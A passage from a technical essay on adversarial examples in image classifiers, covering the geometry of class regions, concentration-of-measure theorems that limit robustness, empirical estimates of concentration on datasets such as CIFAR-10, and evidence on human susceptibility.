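at CIFAR-10's size and about 130,800 at ImageNet's. Those are almost exactly the values in the table for standard networks. By this measure, the samples from a standard network's "cat" region are as spread out as the static from which the search began.

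This could be because the region extends evenly in all directions, or because the search barely moved the pictures. Each direction of static has a variance of 1/12, so removing the variation in one direction requires an average squared movement of 1/12. A search that ends after a squared distance of 50 can remove the variation in at most 600 of the 3,072 directions. Unless its steps also spread the samples out along a few directions, the participation ratio will stay near 2,500 or higher, whatever the region's shape. Salvatore and colleagues treat the link between dimension and distance as a second test of their hypothesis, but the method itself produces part of that link, because a short search leaves the static nearly unchanged.

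The result depends heavily on the starting pictures. If each search began from a picture of a single uniform colour, the end points would form a set of at most three intrinsic dimensions, even in the same network and for the same class, because three numbers describe such a picture and the basic search adds no randomness. Static is a more sensible start for sampling the whole space, but the method still measures only the set of points where searches from static enter the region. The rest of the region could have a different shape.

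The result for standard networks is still informative. A short search from almost any image of static reaches 90% confidence in almost any class, which supports the hypothesis more directly than the participation ratio does. The searches in random planes began from photographs, so they give some independent support. Fort and colleagues also tried other kinds of starting point and found that the choice made no difference, although their estimate depends on whether a search succeeds, not on how its end points are spread.

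In photographs, most of the variation is in coarse features, and the power at spatial frequency k falls roughly as 1/k². Samples from standard networks had a flat spectrum, like static. Samples from more robust networks had steeper spectra, though not as steep as those of photographs. Even for the most robust networks, the samples' main directions of variation overlapped with those of photographs only slightly more than chance. A robust network's region is therefore much more compact than a standard network's, but it doesn't lie along the directions in which photographs vary.

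### Does robustness shrink the region, or does low confidence?

Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers by robust accuracy. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower participation ratios. The ratio also varied widely between classes in the same network. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, it ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and samples from every class looked like static. In the network with 71% robust accuracy, it was 140 for horses, 133 for dogs and 80 for deer, and some samples from these classes were recognizable animals. A smaller set of ImageNet networks, tested on nine classes with a confidence threshold of 0.8, showed the same trend.

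The threshold is a weak point in this comparison. According to an appendix, standard networks are often at least 85% confident when they classify an ImageNet photograph correctly, while robust networks are only 60% to 70% confident. Because a robust network rarely reaches a threshold of 0.8 or 0.9, many real photographs of dogs will fall outside its measured "dog" region. The appendix mentions the difference in confidence when it justifies the threshold but doesn't correct for it.

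This difference extends beyond a few ImageNet networks. Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, compared 71 adversarially trained networks with conventionally trained versions of the same designs. The adversarially trained networks were generally less confident, even on unaltered pictures. Confidence also depended on design choices not inherently tied to adversarial training, such as the activation function and how the network reduces a picture's resolution.

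The measured region can change even when the network's answers stay the same. A classifier turns a score for each class into probabilities. With two classes, the probability of the first is 1/(1 + e^(−m)), where m is its lead in score over the second, so a probability of 0.9 requires a lead of about 2.2. If a developer halves all the scores, every picture keeps its label and robust accuracy doesn't change. But a picture now reaches 0.9 only if its original lead was at least about 4.4, which previously gave a probability of 98.8%. The region above the threshold is therefore smaller, and the search has to travel further from static before it can stop, which also gives it more opportunity to lower the participation ratio.

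It is unclear how much of the trend this explains. A fairer comparison would set each network's threshold at its own typical confidence on correctly classified photographs. The drop from 3,060 to 250 probably would not disappear entirely, because a stricter threshold alone does not obviously explain why samples from the robust networks start to look like animals. But the size of the drop could change, and the two figures are not directly comparable because the regions were not defined in the same way.

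The evidence is also correlational. None of the 18 networks had been trained to have smaller regions, which rules out one kind of circularity, but adversarial training could improve robustness and shrink the regions through separate mechanisms. An experiment that changes the geometry directly would be more informative. *On the Relationship Between Data Manifolds and Adversarial Examples* describes a related experiment, in which aligning a network's gradients with a selected set of the main directions of variation in the data improved its robustness to gradient-based attacks. That is evidence that geometry can affect robustness, though the experiment changed the gradients rather than the size of a class region, and gradient masking could account for some of the improvement.

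### Why the two studies disagree about robust networks

Fort and colleagues concluded that more robust networks have class regions of higher dimension. They used "robust" to mean resistant to accidental damage. One test added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each pixel value, and another used CIFAR-10-C, a set of test pictures with 15 kinds of corruption. Salvatore and colleagues used "robust" to mean resistant to an attacker who searches for the worst change within a limit.

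The earlier team had reason to expect their result to carry over, because previous work had found that robustness to random noise predicted robustness in general, including to attacks. But Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, concluded from their experiments that robustness to attacks and robustness to common perturbations are independent. A few months later, *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reviewed the results and found no agreement on whether adversarial training helps against common corruptions.

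The networks also differed. For the robustness tests, Fort and colleagues trained one type of network at 11 widths, from 15 random starts each, using automatically chosen alterations of the training pictures but no adversarial examples. Networks trained this way typically have a robust accuracy near zero at the usual limit, so they would probably all fall at one end of the range that Salvatore and colleagues studied. Width is also a possible common cause, since wider networks were more accurate and had larger regions, and they may have coped better with corruption for reasons unrelated to region size.

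Even on identical networks, the two estimators could move in opposite directions. Suppose a region has the same variance as static, 1/12 in each of its 3,072 directions, and is stretched tenfold along one of them, ignoring the limits on pixel values. Its participation ratio falls from 3,072 to about 770, because that direction now accounts for most of the sum of the squared variances. But if the region is a solid ellipsoid, the stretched version contains the original. Every random slice that hit the original also hits the stretched version, so the random-plane estimate stays the same or rises.

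The two findings are therefore compatible. Among conventionally trained networks, those more robust to noise and blur may have regions that span a wider angle when seen from a typical photograph, while adversarial training produces regions whose variation is concentrated in fewer directions. Applying both estimators to the same networks, with thresholds matched to each network's confidence, would show whether adversarial training makes the regions smaller or mainly makes their variation less even across directions.

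## Why do some theorems say adversarial examples are unavoidable?

Researchers can study particular networks by counting directions and sampling class regions, but four papers from 2018 proved limits that hold for every classifier. If the data meet certain conditions, most inputs are close to another input that the classifier gets wrong, or at least labels differently. All four proofs use concentration of measure, which is easiest to explain on a sphere.

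### Most of a sphere lies near its equator

The unit sphere in n dimensions consists of all points whose coordinates satisfy x₁² + … + x_n² = 1. By symmetry, every squared coordinate has the same average over the sphere, 1/n, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√n in size. In high dimensions, x₁ closely follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n.

A point's height is x₁, which is 1 at the north pole and 0 at the equator. In 500 dimensions the standard deviation of x₁ is 0.045, so 95% of the sphere's area lies within a height of 0.088 of the equator. On an ordinary globe, where n = 3, the same band contains about 9% of the area. Any direction can serve as north, so nearly all the area of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to any given equator.

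Suppose that a classifier is wrong on 1% of the sphere, and that its errors form a single cap around the north pole. On a globe, this cap reaches down to a latitude of 78.5°, and a random point is on average about 79° from it. In 500 dimensions, there is so little area near the pole that the cap must reach down to a height of 0.104, only 6° north of the equator, so nearly every point on the sphere is close to the cap's edge.

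### The average distance to an error

A cap is the arrangement that keeps errors as far away as possible. This follows from the isoperimetric inequality for the sphere. For any set A, let A_ε be the set of all points within a distance ε of A. If C is a cap with the same area as A, then

area(A_ε) ≥ area(C_ε).

A classifier whose errors have some other shape therefore has at least as many points within ε of an error, for every ε.

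Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, first posted as "Adversarial Spheres", used this inequality to limit the average distance to the nearest error. Let μ be the share of the sphere on which the classifier is wrong, and let Φ⁻¹(p) be the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. The calculation has three steps:

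1. A cap with a share μ of the area has its edge at height h = Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n.
2. A point at height x₁, below the edge, is about h − x₁ away from the cap. Near the equator, a short step north raises a point by almost the full length of the step.
3. Heights average zero over the sphere, so the average distance is about h. Points already inside the cap have a distance of zero, but when μ is small they barely affect the average.

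The average distance to an error is therefore at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n.

For n = 500 and μ = 1%, this is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. Two random points on the sphere are about √2 ≈ 1.41 apart, because their directions are nearly perpendicular. So an average point is nearly 14 times closer to the nearest error than to another random point. The proof sketch in the paper's appendix has an extra factor of √2 in the distance, but the paper's simulated caps match the formula without it.

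Making errors rarer increases the distance very slowly. In 500 dimensions, the limit is 0.21 for an error rate of one in a million and 0.27 for one in a billion. To double the distance from its value at a 1% error rate, a developer would have to cut the rate to about one in 600,000. If the error rate is zero, the theorem sets no limit.

### Networks trained on two spheres

Gilmer and colleagues tested the theorem on an artificial task in which the correct answer is always known. Points on a sphere of radius 1 belong to one class, and points on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre belong to the other. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points in 500 dimensions. It made no errors on 20 million new random points.

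Their attack then followed the gradient of the loss from a random point, rescaling the point to its original radius after every step so that its correct label could not change. It found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. In one two-dimensional slice, the network misclassified the entire circle where the slice cut the outer sphere, even though such errors were far too rare for random testing to find.

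These errors were somewhat closer than the theorem requires. Ten million correct answers on the inner sphere mean that the error rate there is very probably below 3 in 10 million. At that rate, the theorem allows an average distance of up to 0.22.

A larger experiment compared 60 networks of three designs, including one with eight layers and 29 million parameters, at various stages of training. Whenever errors were frequent enough to estimate their rate, the average distance to an error was close to the theoretical maximum for that rate. Some networks appeared to slightly exceed the maximum, partly because the attack doesn't always find the nearest error. On this task, a better design could have moved the errors much further away only by making them rarer.

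The simplest design makes it clear how a nearly perfect network can have errors close to most inputs. It computes a weighted sum

α₁z₁² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀²,

where z is a rotated copy of the input, and assigns the input to the inner sphere if the sum is below 1. The network makes no errors if every coefficient α lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, most of the coefficients lay outside this range, yet the network made no errors on 20 million random points. The paper's estimates of such a network's error rate range from 10^−20 to 10^−11. A random point spreads its length over all 500 coordinates, so coefficients that are too high and too low cancel out. An attacker can shift the length onto coordinates whose coefficients are above 1 until the sum passes 1. When the researchers trained the same design on 50 million points, all 500 coefficients ended up in the correct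 range, and the network had no adversarial examples on either sphere.

### Four sets of conditions

The other three papers replace the uniform sphere with broader assumptions. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that a smooth function generates the data from random noise. *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) allows any distribution on a sphere or cube that is not too dense at any point. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) covers every space in which measure concentrates.

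| Theorem | Data and distance | What is fixed | What follows for any classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Uniform on a sphere; L2 | An error rate μ above zero | The average distance to an error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Any bounded density on a sphere or cube; several norms | The density bound, and a class label covering at most half the space | Most inputs from that class are misclassified or close to a different label |
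| Fawzi and colleagues | Output of a smooth generator fed with Gaussian noise; any norm | The generator's smoothness, and no label given to more than half the data | Most inputs are close to one with a different label |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Any concentrated probability distribution; any metric | An error rate above a threshold that depends on the distance | Most inputs are close to an error |

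**Bounded density.** Suppose that a classifier gives the label "cat" to at most half of the sphere. The rest covers at least half, so by the isoperimetric inequality the points within ε of it cover nearly everything. The remaining points are safe, since the classifier labels them "cat" and no step of length ε changes that. Their share of the sphere is at most

s(ε) = √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).

Actual cats need not be spread uniformly over the sphere. But if their density is nowhere more than V times the uniform density, then at most a share V · s(ε) of them can be safe. In 500 dimensions with ε = 0.2, s(ε) is about 0.00003, so with V = 1,000, at least 97% of cats are misclassified or lie within 0.2 of another label. Once V exceeds about 34,000, the theorem no longer implies that any cat is vulnerable. V is that large for a class spread evenly over 1/34,000 of the sphere. *Adversarial Examples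 Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves a converse, that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in a small part of the space.

Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 lie in a cube instead of a sphere. For L2 steps, the safe share of the cube is at most 1 − Φ(√(2π)ε), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The paper's simplified version has an exponent twice as large as this formula justifies, so the figures here use the formula itself. At ε = 1, the safe share is at most 0.6% in any number of dimensions. For comparison, two random points in CIFAR-10's space are typically 22.6 apart.

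The same formula applies to L-infinity, but it is much weaker there because the limits are so small. At the usual limit of 8/255, as much as 47% of the cube could be safe. A classifier that only checks whether a picture's first number is above 0.5 reaches this figure. An attacker can change that number by only 8/255, or about 0.031, so only pictures within that distance of the dividing line are vulnerable.

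A high ambient dimension is not enough to make a task vulnerable. Replacing each pixel of the MNIST digits with a b by b block of identical pixels multiplies the dimension by b² and every L2 distance between images by b. Shafahi and colleagues prove that the unavoidable vulnerability stays the same relative to the size of the images. The enlarged digits occupy a smaller fraction of their space, so the bound on their density is higher, which cancels the effect of the extra dimensions.

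Fawzi and colleagues treat pictures as outputs of a smooth function g of d independent standard normal numbers. In the simplest version, moving the input of g by a distance t moves the picture by at most Lt. The proof uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality: if a set has probability Φ(a), then the points within t of it have probability at least Φ(a + t).

Suppose two labels each cover half the data, so that a = 0. The points in the first label's region or within t of it have probability at least Φ(t). The region itself accounts for 1/2, so the points with the second label that are within t of it have probability at least Φ(t) − 1/2. The same is true with the labels swapped, so the points within t of the other label's region have total probability at least 2Φ(t) − 1, which is 95% for t = 2. At least 95% of pictures are therefore within a distance 2L of a picture with the other label. If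 L = 1 and the pictures have a typical length of √d, like the random inputs, this distance is 20% of that length for d = 100 and 2% for d = 10,000.

A related theorem in the same paper offers an explanation of transfer. If two classifiers disagree on at most a share δ of the pictures, and neither label is too common, the guaranteed share of pictures on which one small change alters both answers is only 2δ lower than the guaranteed share for a single classifier. Tramèr and colleagues had proposed a different explanation, in which transfer depends on how many dimensions the errors around a picture fill.

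The theorem also applies to human judgement, since a person sorting pictures is a classifier. Fawzi and colleagues therefore conclude that if small changes can't fool people, natural images do not come from a smooth generator with very many inputs. Their calculations also leave much of the fragility of existing networks unexplained. Using a generator trained on CIFAR-10, they found that at least a quarter of its pictures must be vulnerable to changes of at most 10% of a picture's typical length. Changes of about 0.02% fooled ordinary networks on a quarter of the pictures, and changes of about 0.2% did the same to an adversarially trained network. Those networks were 50 to 500 times more fragile than the bound requires. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, likewise concludes that the sphere theorem probably does not explain practical adversarial examples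 by itself.

The Gaussian inequality also applies to noisy copies of a single photograph, because adding Gaussian noise gives the copies a Gaussian distribution. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) uses this to bound the distance from a copy to the nearest error. If the noise has standard deviation σ in each of the photograph's numbers and the network misclassifies a share μ of the copies, the median distance is at most σΦ⁻¹(1 − μ). For σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, at least half the copies lie within about 0.23 of an error. The noise itself moves a CIFAR-10 photograph by about 5.5.

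**Any concentrated space.** Mahloujifar and colleagues start from the concentration function α(b). Take every set that contains at least half the probability and measure how much probability lies more than b away from it; α(b) is the largest such amount. In a concentrated space, α(b) falls quickly as b grows. Their proof has two steps:

1. Suppose the error rate is above α(b₁), and that at least half of all inputs were more than b₁ from any error. By the definition of α, everything except a share α(b₁) would lie within b₁ of those inputs. The errors have a larger share than that, so at least one error would lie within b₁ of them, which contradicts the assumption. Hence more than half of all inputs are within b₁ of an error.
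2. These inputs now contain more than half the probability, so the definition applies to them too. All inputs except a share α(b₂) are within b₁ + b₂ of an error.

On the 500-dimensional sphere with an error rate of 1%, this argument shows that 99% of inputs lie within about 0.26 of an error. The exact cap calculation gives a tighter bound of 0.21, but the theorem also applies to solid balls, cubes, Gaussian distributions, rotation matrices and several discrete spaces without a separate proof for each.

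### A changed label is not always an error

The theorems do not all count the same event. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, distinguish three definitions of an adversarial example, according to what one compares with the classifier's answer on the changed input:

- the correct label of the changed input, as in the theorems of Gilmer and colleagues and Mahloujifar and colleagues;
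- the classifier's own answer on the original input, as Fawzi and colleagues do;
- the correct label of the original input, which is the comparison that Shafahi and colleagues make.

The choice of definition matters when the true classes touch. Suppose a classifier always correctly identifies whether a point on the 500-dimensional sphere is north or south of the equator. It has no adversarial examples under the first definition, but under the other two, about 97% of points have one within 0.1, because a short step takes them across the equator. The correct answer also changes there, so nobody would call this a failure.

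For photographs, the definitions usually agree, since a small change rarely turns a cat into a dog. But the example shows how two of the theorems can hold for a perfect classifier, while the two that assume the classifier makes some errors do not apply. Diochnos and colleagues also caution that the limits proved by 2018 hold for specific distributions, which do not include the ones that generate images or voices.

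### Close failures can be rare and hard to find

All four theorems concern the distance to a failure or a changed label. That distance doesn't determine how common failures are or what shape they have. Errors can lie close to every input and still be too rare for random testing to find, as with the failing cube that fills less than one part in 10^86 of picture space. On the 500-dimensional sphere, errors that lie on one equator have zero area, but their average distance from a random point is only 0.036, about a third of the distance to the 1% cap.

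The theorems also provide little information about dimension. Like the class regions of a network, any error set with positive area has full dimension in the strict sense, so assuming an error rate of 1% doesn't determine how many separate regions there are, or how long and thin they are. Salvatore and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about closeness by assuming a region's dimension and width, whereas the isoperimetric argument requires only the region's share of the probability.

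How hard a failure is to find depends on how the tester searches. If the errors form the 1% cap, a tester who draws fresh random points will find one in about 100 attempts. Random steps of length 0.2 from a point on the equator will almost certainly never reach one, because each step changes the height by about 0.009 and the cap begins at 0.104. Similarly, random noise rarely fools an image classifier. A step of length 0.1 due north comes very close to the cap's edge, but the tester has to know the direction.

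A proof that a nearby error exists doesn't show how to find it. Gilmer and colleagues note that finding the nearest error is in general NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Shafahi and colleagues list computational difficulty as one reason a system might escape attack in practice even though adversarial examples exist. A separate paper, *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019), describes attacks that provably find nearby errors in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the dimension, as long as the initial error rate is not vanishingly small.

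## Do real data meet the conditions of those theorems?

The theorems in the last section apply to data that are widely spread, and photographs don't appear to be. Some researchers have measured how quickly a set of real images grows when every image within a small distance of it is added. Others have estimated how small a share of the space a class of images occupies. Both kinds of measurement suggest that the theorems guarantee little about photographs at the usual limits on attack size, even though image classifiers remain easy to attack.

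### Estimating concentration from samples

The general theorem that Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody proved in 2018 depends on the data through a single function. Write μ(E) for the probability of a set E of inputs and, as before, E_ε for the set of all inputs within ε of it. Then

h(α, ε) = the smallest possible μ(E_ε) among sets E with μ(E) ≥ α.

An attacker with budget ε can reach an error from every input in a classifier's expanded error set. If the classifier is wrong on a share α of inputs, its error rate under attack is therefore at least h(α, ε), and its robust accuracy is at most 1 − h(α, ε).

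Nobody knows μ for photographs or can check every set. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, replaced μ with counts of sample images and searched only among simple sets. For the L-infinity norm, their program groups the densest part of the training images into boxes and treats everything outside the boxes as the error set. Expanding the error set by ε trims ε from every side of every box. They prove that the best set of this kind approaches the true optimum as the numbers of boxes and samples grow together, but their program may not find it.

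If such a search misses the best set, the number it returns is too high, so the result is an upper bound on h. This bound shows that concentration alone can't force robust accuracy below a certain level, not that robust accuracy must stay below it.

*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) searched among half-spaces instead. A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary, and expanding it only moves the boundary. The expanding half-space takes in new images slowly if the images vary a lot in the direction the boundary moves.

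Suppose the error set is the 5% of pictures in which one particular number is lowest, and this number is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.25. An attacker can change it by 8/255, or about an eighth of a standard deviation. The share of pictures within reach of an error is then Φ(−1.645 + 0.125), or about 6.4%.

The two methods gave very different results:

| Data and L-infinity limit | Minimum error rate | Share within reach of an error, boxes | Share within reach of an error, half-spaces |
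|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise in 784 dimensions, 1.0 | 5% | 89.75% | 26.37% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1% | 7.24% | 1.75% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), 0.3 | 5% | 17.46% | 8.01% |
| SVHN (street numbers), 0.01 | 5% | 10.17% | 5.56% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5% | 18.13% | 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 5% | 28.83% | 7.34% |

The Gaussian case tests the search methods, because theory gives the exact answer, 25.95%. The search using half-spaces came very close to it, while the search using boxes was far off. For real images, the true values are unknown but can't be much above the half-space figures, which Prescott and colleagues measured on images held out from the search. So no theorem that uses only the distribution of CIFAR-10 images and an error rate of about 5% can prove an error rate under attack much above 6.3% at the usual limit.

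### Trained networks do far worse

In 2019 the main point of comparison was an adversarially trained network by Madry and colleagues. It misclassified 12.7% of CIFAR-10 images without an attack and 52.96% under attack. For a similar normal error rate, Mahloujifar and colleagues found an error set that grew to only 29.21%. The MNIST figures were much closer, at 10.70% for the network and 8.28% for the error set. Mahloujifar and colleagues took this as a sign that the network was near its limit, but the half-space estimate of 1.75% makes that unlikely.

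Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has improved a good deal since then. RobustBench, the public ranking, now lists the Madry network at 44.04% and the top entry, trained with an additional 300 million synthetic images, at 73.71%. That entry still ranked first in June 2026, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, lists a modified version of it as the most robust, at 75.28%, but a stronger attack reduced that version's accuracy to 73.10%. CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, is much harder, with a best robust accuracy of 42.66%.

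The top CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 6.3% of images normally and 26.3% under attack, an increase of 20 percentage points. The half-space that Prescott and colleagues found grew by about one percentage point. They conclude that concentration is not an important cause of existing classifiers' vulnerability on these datasets.

That conclusion seems right, but the result does not provide a better classifier. To build one that fails only inside the half-space, a developer would need the correct label of every picture outside it, and Prescott and colleagues note that such a classifier may not be learnable. Adversarial training also lowers ordinary accuracy. Bunzel found an average loss of 7.9 percentage points across the 41 CIFAR-10 networks that could be compared with an exact counterpart trained without it.

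### Where trained networks make their mistakes

It would be surprising if a trained network's error set were a half-space, because the network would then fail on exactly those pictures in which one number is low. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, make this objection precise with two classes, each a Gaussian cloud. They prove that the slowest-growing error set is a half-space, which for small error rates lies on the far side of one cloud. Every input there has the same label as its neighbours, so a simple rule would classify it correctly. Real classifiers are more likely to make mistakes near the border between the clouds.

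They therefore restricted the search to error sets whose pictures are ambiguous to people. CIFAR-10H, a companion to CIFAR-10, records how several people labelled each of the 10,000 test pictures. The label uncertainty of a picture is

1 − (share of people who chose the official label) + (largest share who chose any other label).

If 90% of people choose the official label "cat" and 10% choose "dog", the uncertainty is 0.2. If only 30% choose "cat" and 70% choose "dog", the uncertainty is 1.4, and the official label is probably wrong. The average uncertainty was below 0.1 for all test pictures, but between 0.17 and 0.23 for the pictures that leading robust networks misclassified.

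Zhang and Evans prove that the smallest expansion among error sets with uncertainty of at least 0.17 determines the highest robust accuracy possible for classifiers whose errors are that ambiguous, just as the smallest expansion in the original search does for classifiers in general. For classifiers with a normal error rate of at least 8%, they put this limit at about 82%, compared with 90% without the restriction. The best network at the time had reached a robust accuracy of 66%.

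The 82% limit comes from a heuristic search, so the true limit could be higher. The threshold of 0.17 describes the mistakes of existing networks, which future networks may not share.

Ambiguous pictures also account for only a small part of the observed failures. When Zhang and Evans let one robust network decline to answer on the most ambiguous 2% of test pictures, its robust accuracy rose from 59.5% to 60.4%. These figures imply that the network had failed under attack on about 170 of those 200 pictures. But it had failed on about 4,050 pictures in all, and people agreed more about the other 3,880 or so.

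### Small, separated sets

In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal call a class "concentrated" if nearly all its probability lies in a set of volume at most Ce^(−an), where n is the ambient dimension and C and a are positive constants. The term is confusing because "concentration of measure" usually refers to a property of widely spread distributions, such as the uniform distribution on a sphere. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, call such a class "localized" instead.

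Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier requires at least one localized class. Their proof uses the fact that a picture is safe only if it lies more than ε inside the region that the classifier assigns to its class. In high dimensions, removing a layer of thickness ε from a region removes nearly all its volume. For example, shrinking a 100-dimensional ball from radius 1 to radius 0.9 leaves 0.9^100 of its volume, or about 0.003%. If most pictures of a class are safe, they must fit inside the small volume that remains.

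Localization is not enough, because two classes could occupy the same small set, so Pal and colleagues add a condition on separation. Suppose each class k has a set S_k that contains all but a share δ of its pictures, and at most a share γ of the class lies within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Then some classifier has an error rate under attack of at most δ + γ. Roughly, this classifier gives label k to everything within ε of S_k and resolves the overlaps.

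Their main example shows how the density bound fails. One class lies within 0.1 radians of a point P on a sphere and becomes ever denser toward P. The other class is uniform over the rest of the sphere. The density of the first class has no upper limit, so the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues sets no limit on how robustly that class can be classified. Robust classification is easy here because, in 500 dimensions, nearly all of the second class lies near the equator relative to P, and a flat boundary 0.2 radians from P protects the whole first class against steps of up to 0.1 radians.

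### How localized are real images?

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated localization for three collections: vegetable seeds, food, and AI-generated pictures sorted by the program that made them. For each class, they fitted a box around the images, aligned with the images' main directions of variation, and computed

λ = −ln(volume of the box) / n.

For the seeds, λ averaged 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 by 96. A λ of 0.80 means a typical class fits in a box with about 10^−1,067 of the space's volume.

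A class that fits in such a box must have a density of at least e^(λn) somewhere. With a density that high, the cube theorem of Shafahi and colleagues gives no information unless the attacker's mean squared change per number exceeds roughly λ/π. For λ = 0.80, that threshold is about 0.25, which corresponds to changing every number by half the brightness range. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that successful attacks typically need a mean squared change between 10^−6 and 10^−4.

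The estimates of λ are rough. Each seed class had only 300 original images, which the researchers expanded to 30,000 with rotations, crops and other alterations. At 96 by 96 pixels, there are barely more images than dimensions, which makes the box artificially thin. Having so few images would add about 0.4 to λ even if all 30,000 were independent, and altered copies are not. New images of the same class might also fall outside the box. These problems make the increase in λ with resolution uncertain, but they don't change the conclusion about the theorem. For the theorem to matter at a mean squared change of 10^−4, λ would have to be about 0.0003, and the lowest value reported for any class was 0.66.

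### More pixels, smaller changes

If the theorems don't apply, the number of pixels might have little effect on vulnerability. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this by shrinking the same high-resolution images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels on each side. They trained four network designs at each resolution on each collection, either normally or with one of three defences, which gave 192 networks. For each network, they found the mean squared change at which attacks succeeded on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

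The required change fell steadily as resolution increased. From 64 to 400 pixels, the change needed for the most robust network fell about sixfold for food, fifteenfold for seeds, and more than twentyfold for the AI-generated pictures. Making the network output a particular wrong class, rather than just any wrong class, required on average 3.5 to 3.8 times the mean squared change at 64 pixels and 2.3 to 3.9 times at 400.

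These results measure the change per number. Because an image 400 pixels on a side has 39 times as many numbers as one 64 pixels on a side, the total L2 length of the required step grew, from about 2.9 to 4.6 for seeds and from 2.0 to 5.2 for food. If concentration of measure set the distance to an error, as in the cube theorem, the L2 length would stay constant and the change per number would fall 39-fold. If the extra pixels only repeated existing ones, the change per number would stay constant. The measurements lie between these two cases.

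Larger images make networks more fragile relative to image size, but not for the reason the theorems give. The experiment can't separate the effect of dimension from other effects of resolution, such as fine detail that networks rely on. In the AI-generated collection, the most robust design also changed with resolution. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from geometry, the data or the networks.

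### Are people a counterexample?

Small changes to images rarely seem to fool people, even though people sometimes make classification errors, such as confusing a 6 with a badly written 5. Pal and colleagues use this as evidence against strong impossibility claims, but they assume that people are robust and do not test it.

Experiments have found that adversarial changes to pictures have small effects on people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed people pictures for less than a tenth of a second and found that changes designed to fool many networks at once also shifted people's answers. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time pressure and asked people which of two altered pictures looked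 more like, for example, a cat. People chose the picture altered toward "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than two of the 255 brightness steps.

A slight bias in a forced choice is much milder than the collapse in accuracy seen in ordinary networks. But nobody can compute a gradient through a person's visual system, so both teams had to use changes designed for networks. Testing a network with attacks designed for other networks often underestimates its vulnerability, and the same may be true of people. Human vision is good evidence that classifiers much more robust than today's are possible, but not that people have no adversarial examples.

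People also don't reach 100% on the benchmark itself. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), who trained the top-ranked network, studied how robust accuracy grows with model size and training data, and predicted that it would level off at about 90%. In a small study, they showed people the altered pictures that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some altered pictures no longer matched their original labels. A limit of 8/255 sometimes allows an attacker to change the correct answer, so part of the top network's 26.3% error rate comes from a flaw in the test.

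### Which impossibility claims survive for images?

These theorems do not show that high dimension alone makes adversarial examples unavoidable for photographs. The sphere theorem assumes a distribution that photographs don't have, and the density theorem gives no information at realistic attack sizes. The general theorem about concentrated spaces applies to CIFAR-10, but it can guarantee only about one additional percentage point of error at the usual limit on attack size. The theorem about smooth generators holds for the images those generators produce, but how well it describes photographs is still unsettled.

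The result about noisy copies of a single photograph still holds, because adding Gaussian noise creates exactly the distribution the proof requires. It relates robustness to the network's error rate on those copies, and developers can reduce that rate.

Robust classifiers may also exist but be too hard to find. Pal and colleagues stress that their theorem provides no general method for building one and is compatible with proofs that finding them can be computationally hard. The 20-point gap on CIFAR-10 could reflect this difficulty or just the weaknesses of current training methods.

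## What does a high dimension mean for a search for failures?

A tester can't check every input in a high-dimensional failing region, but can still find one failure or estimate how often the model fails. Whether developers can remove all the failures depends on how much of the region a single repair or proof covers. The argument that high dimension defeats testing relies on the number of tests needed to check every input, which has little bearing on the other tasks.

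### Counting the tests

Suppose that a test at one input tells us about every input within a distance r, and nothing about inputs further away. How many tests would it take to learn about a whole ball of radius R in d dimensions? The volume of a ball of radius r is c·r^d, where c depends only on d. N small balls have a total volume of at most N·c·r^d, and they can't cover the large ball unless this is at least c·R^d. Cancelling c gives

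N ≥ (R/r)^d.

The smallest N that works is the covering number. If R is twice r, the bound is:

- about 3.4 × 10^7 tests for d = 25;
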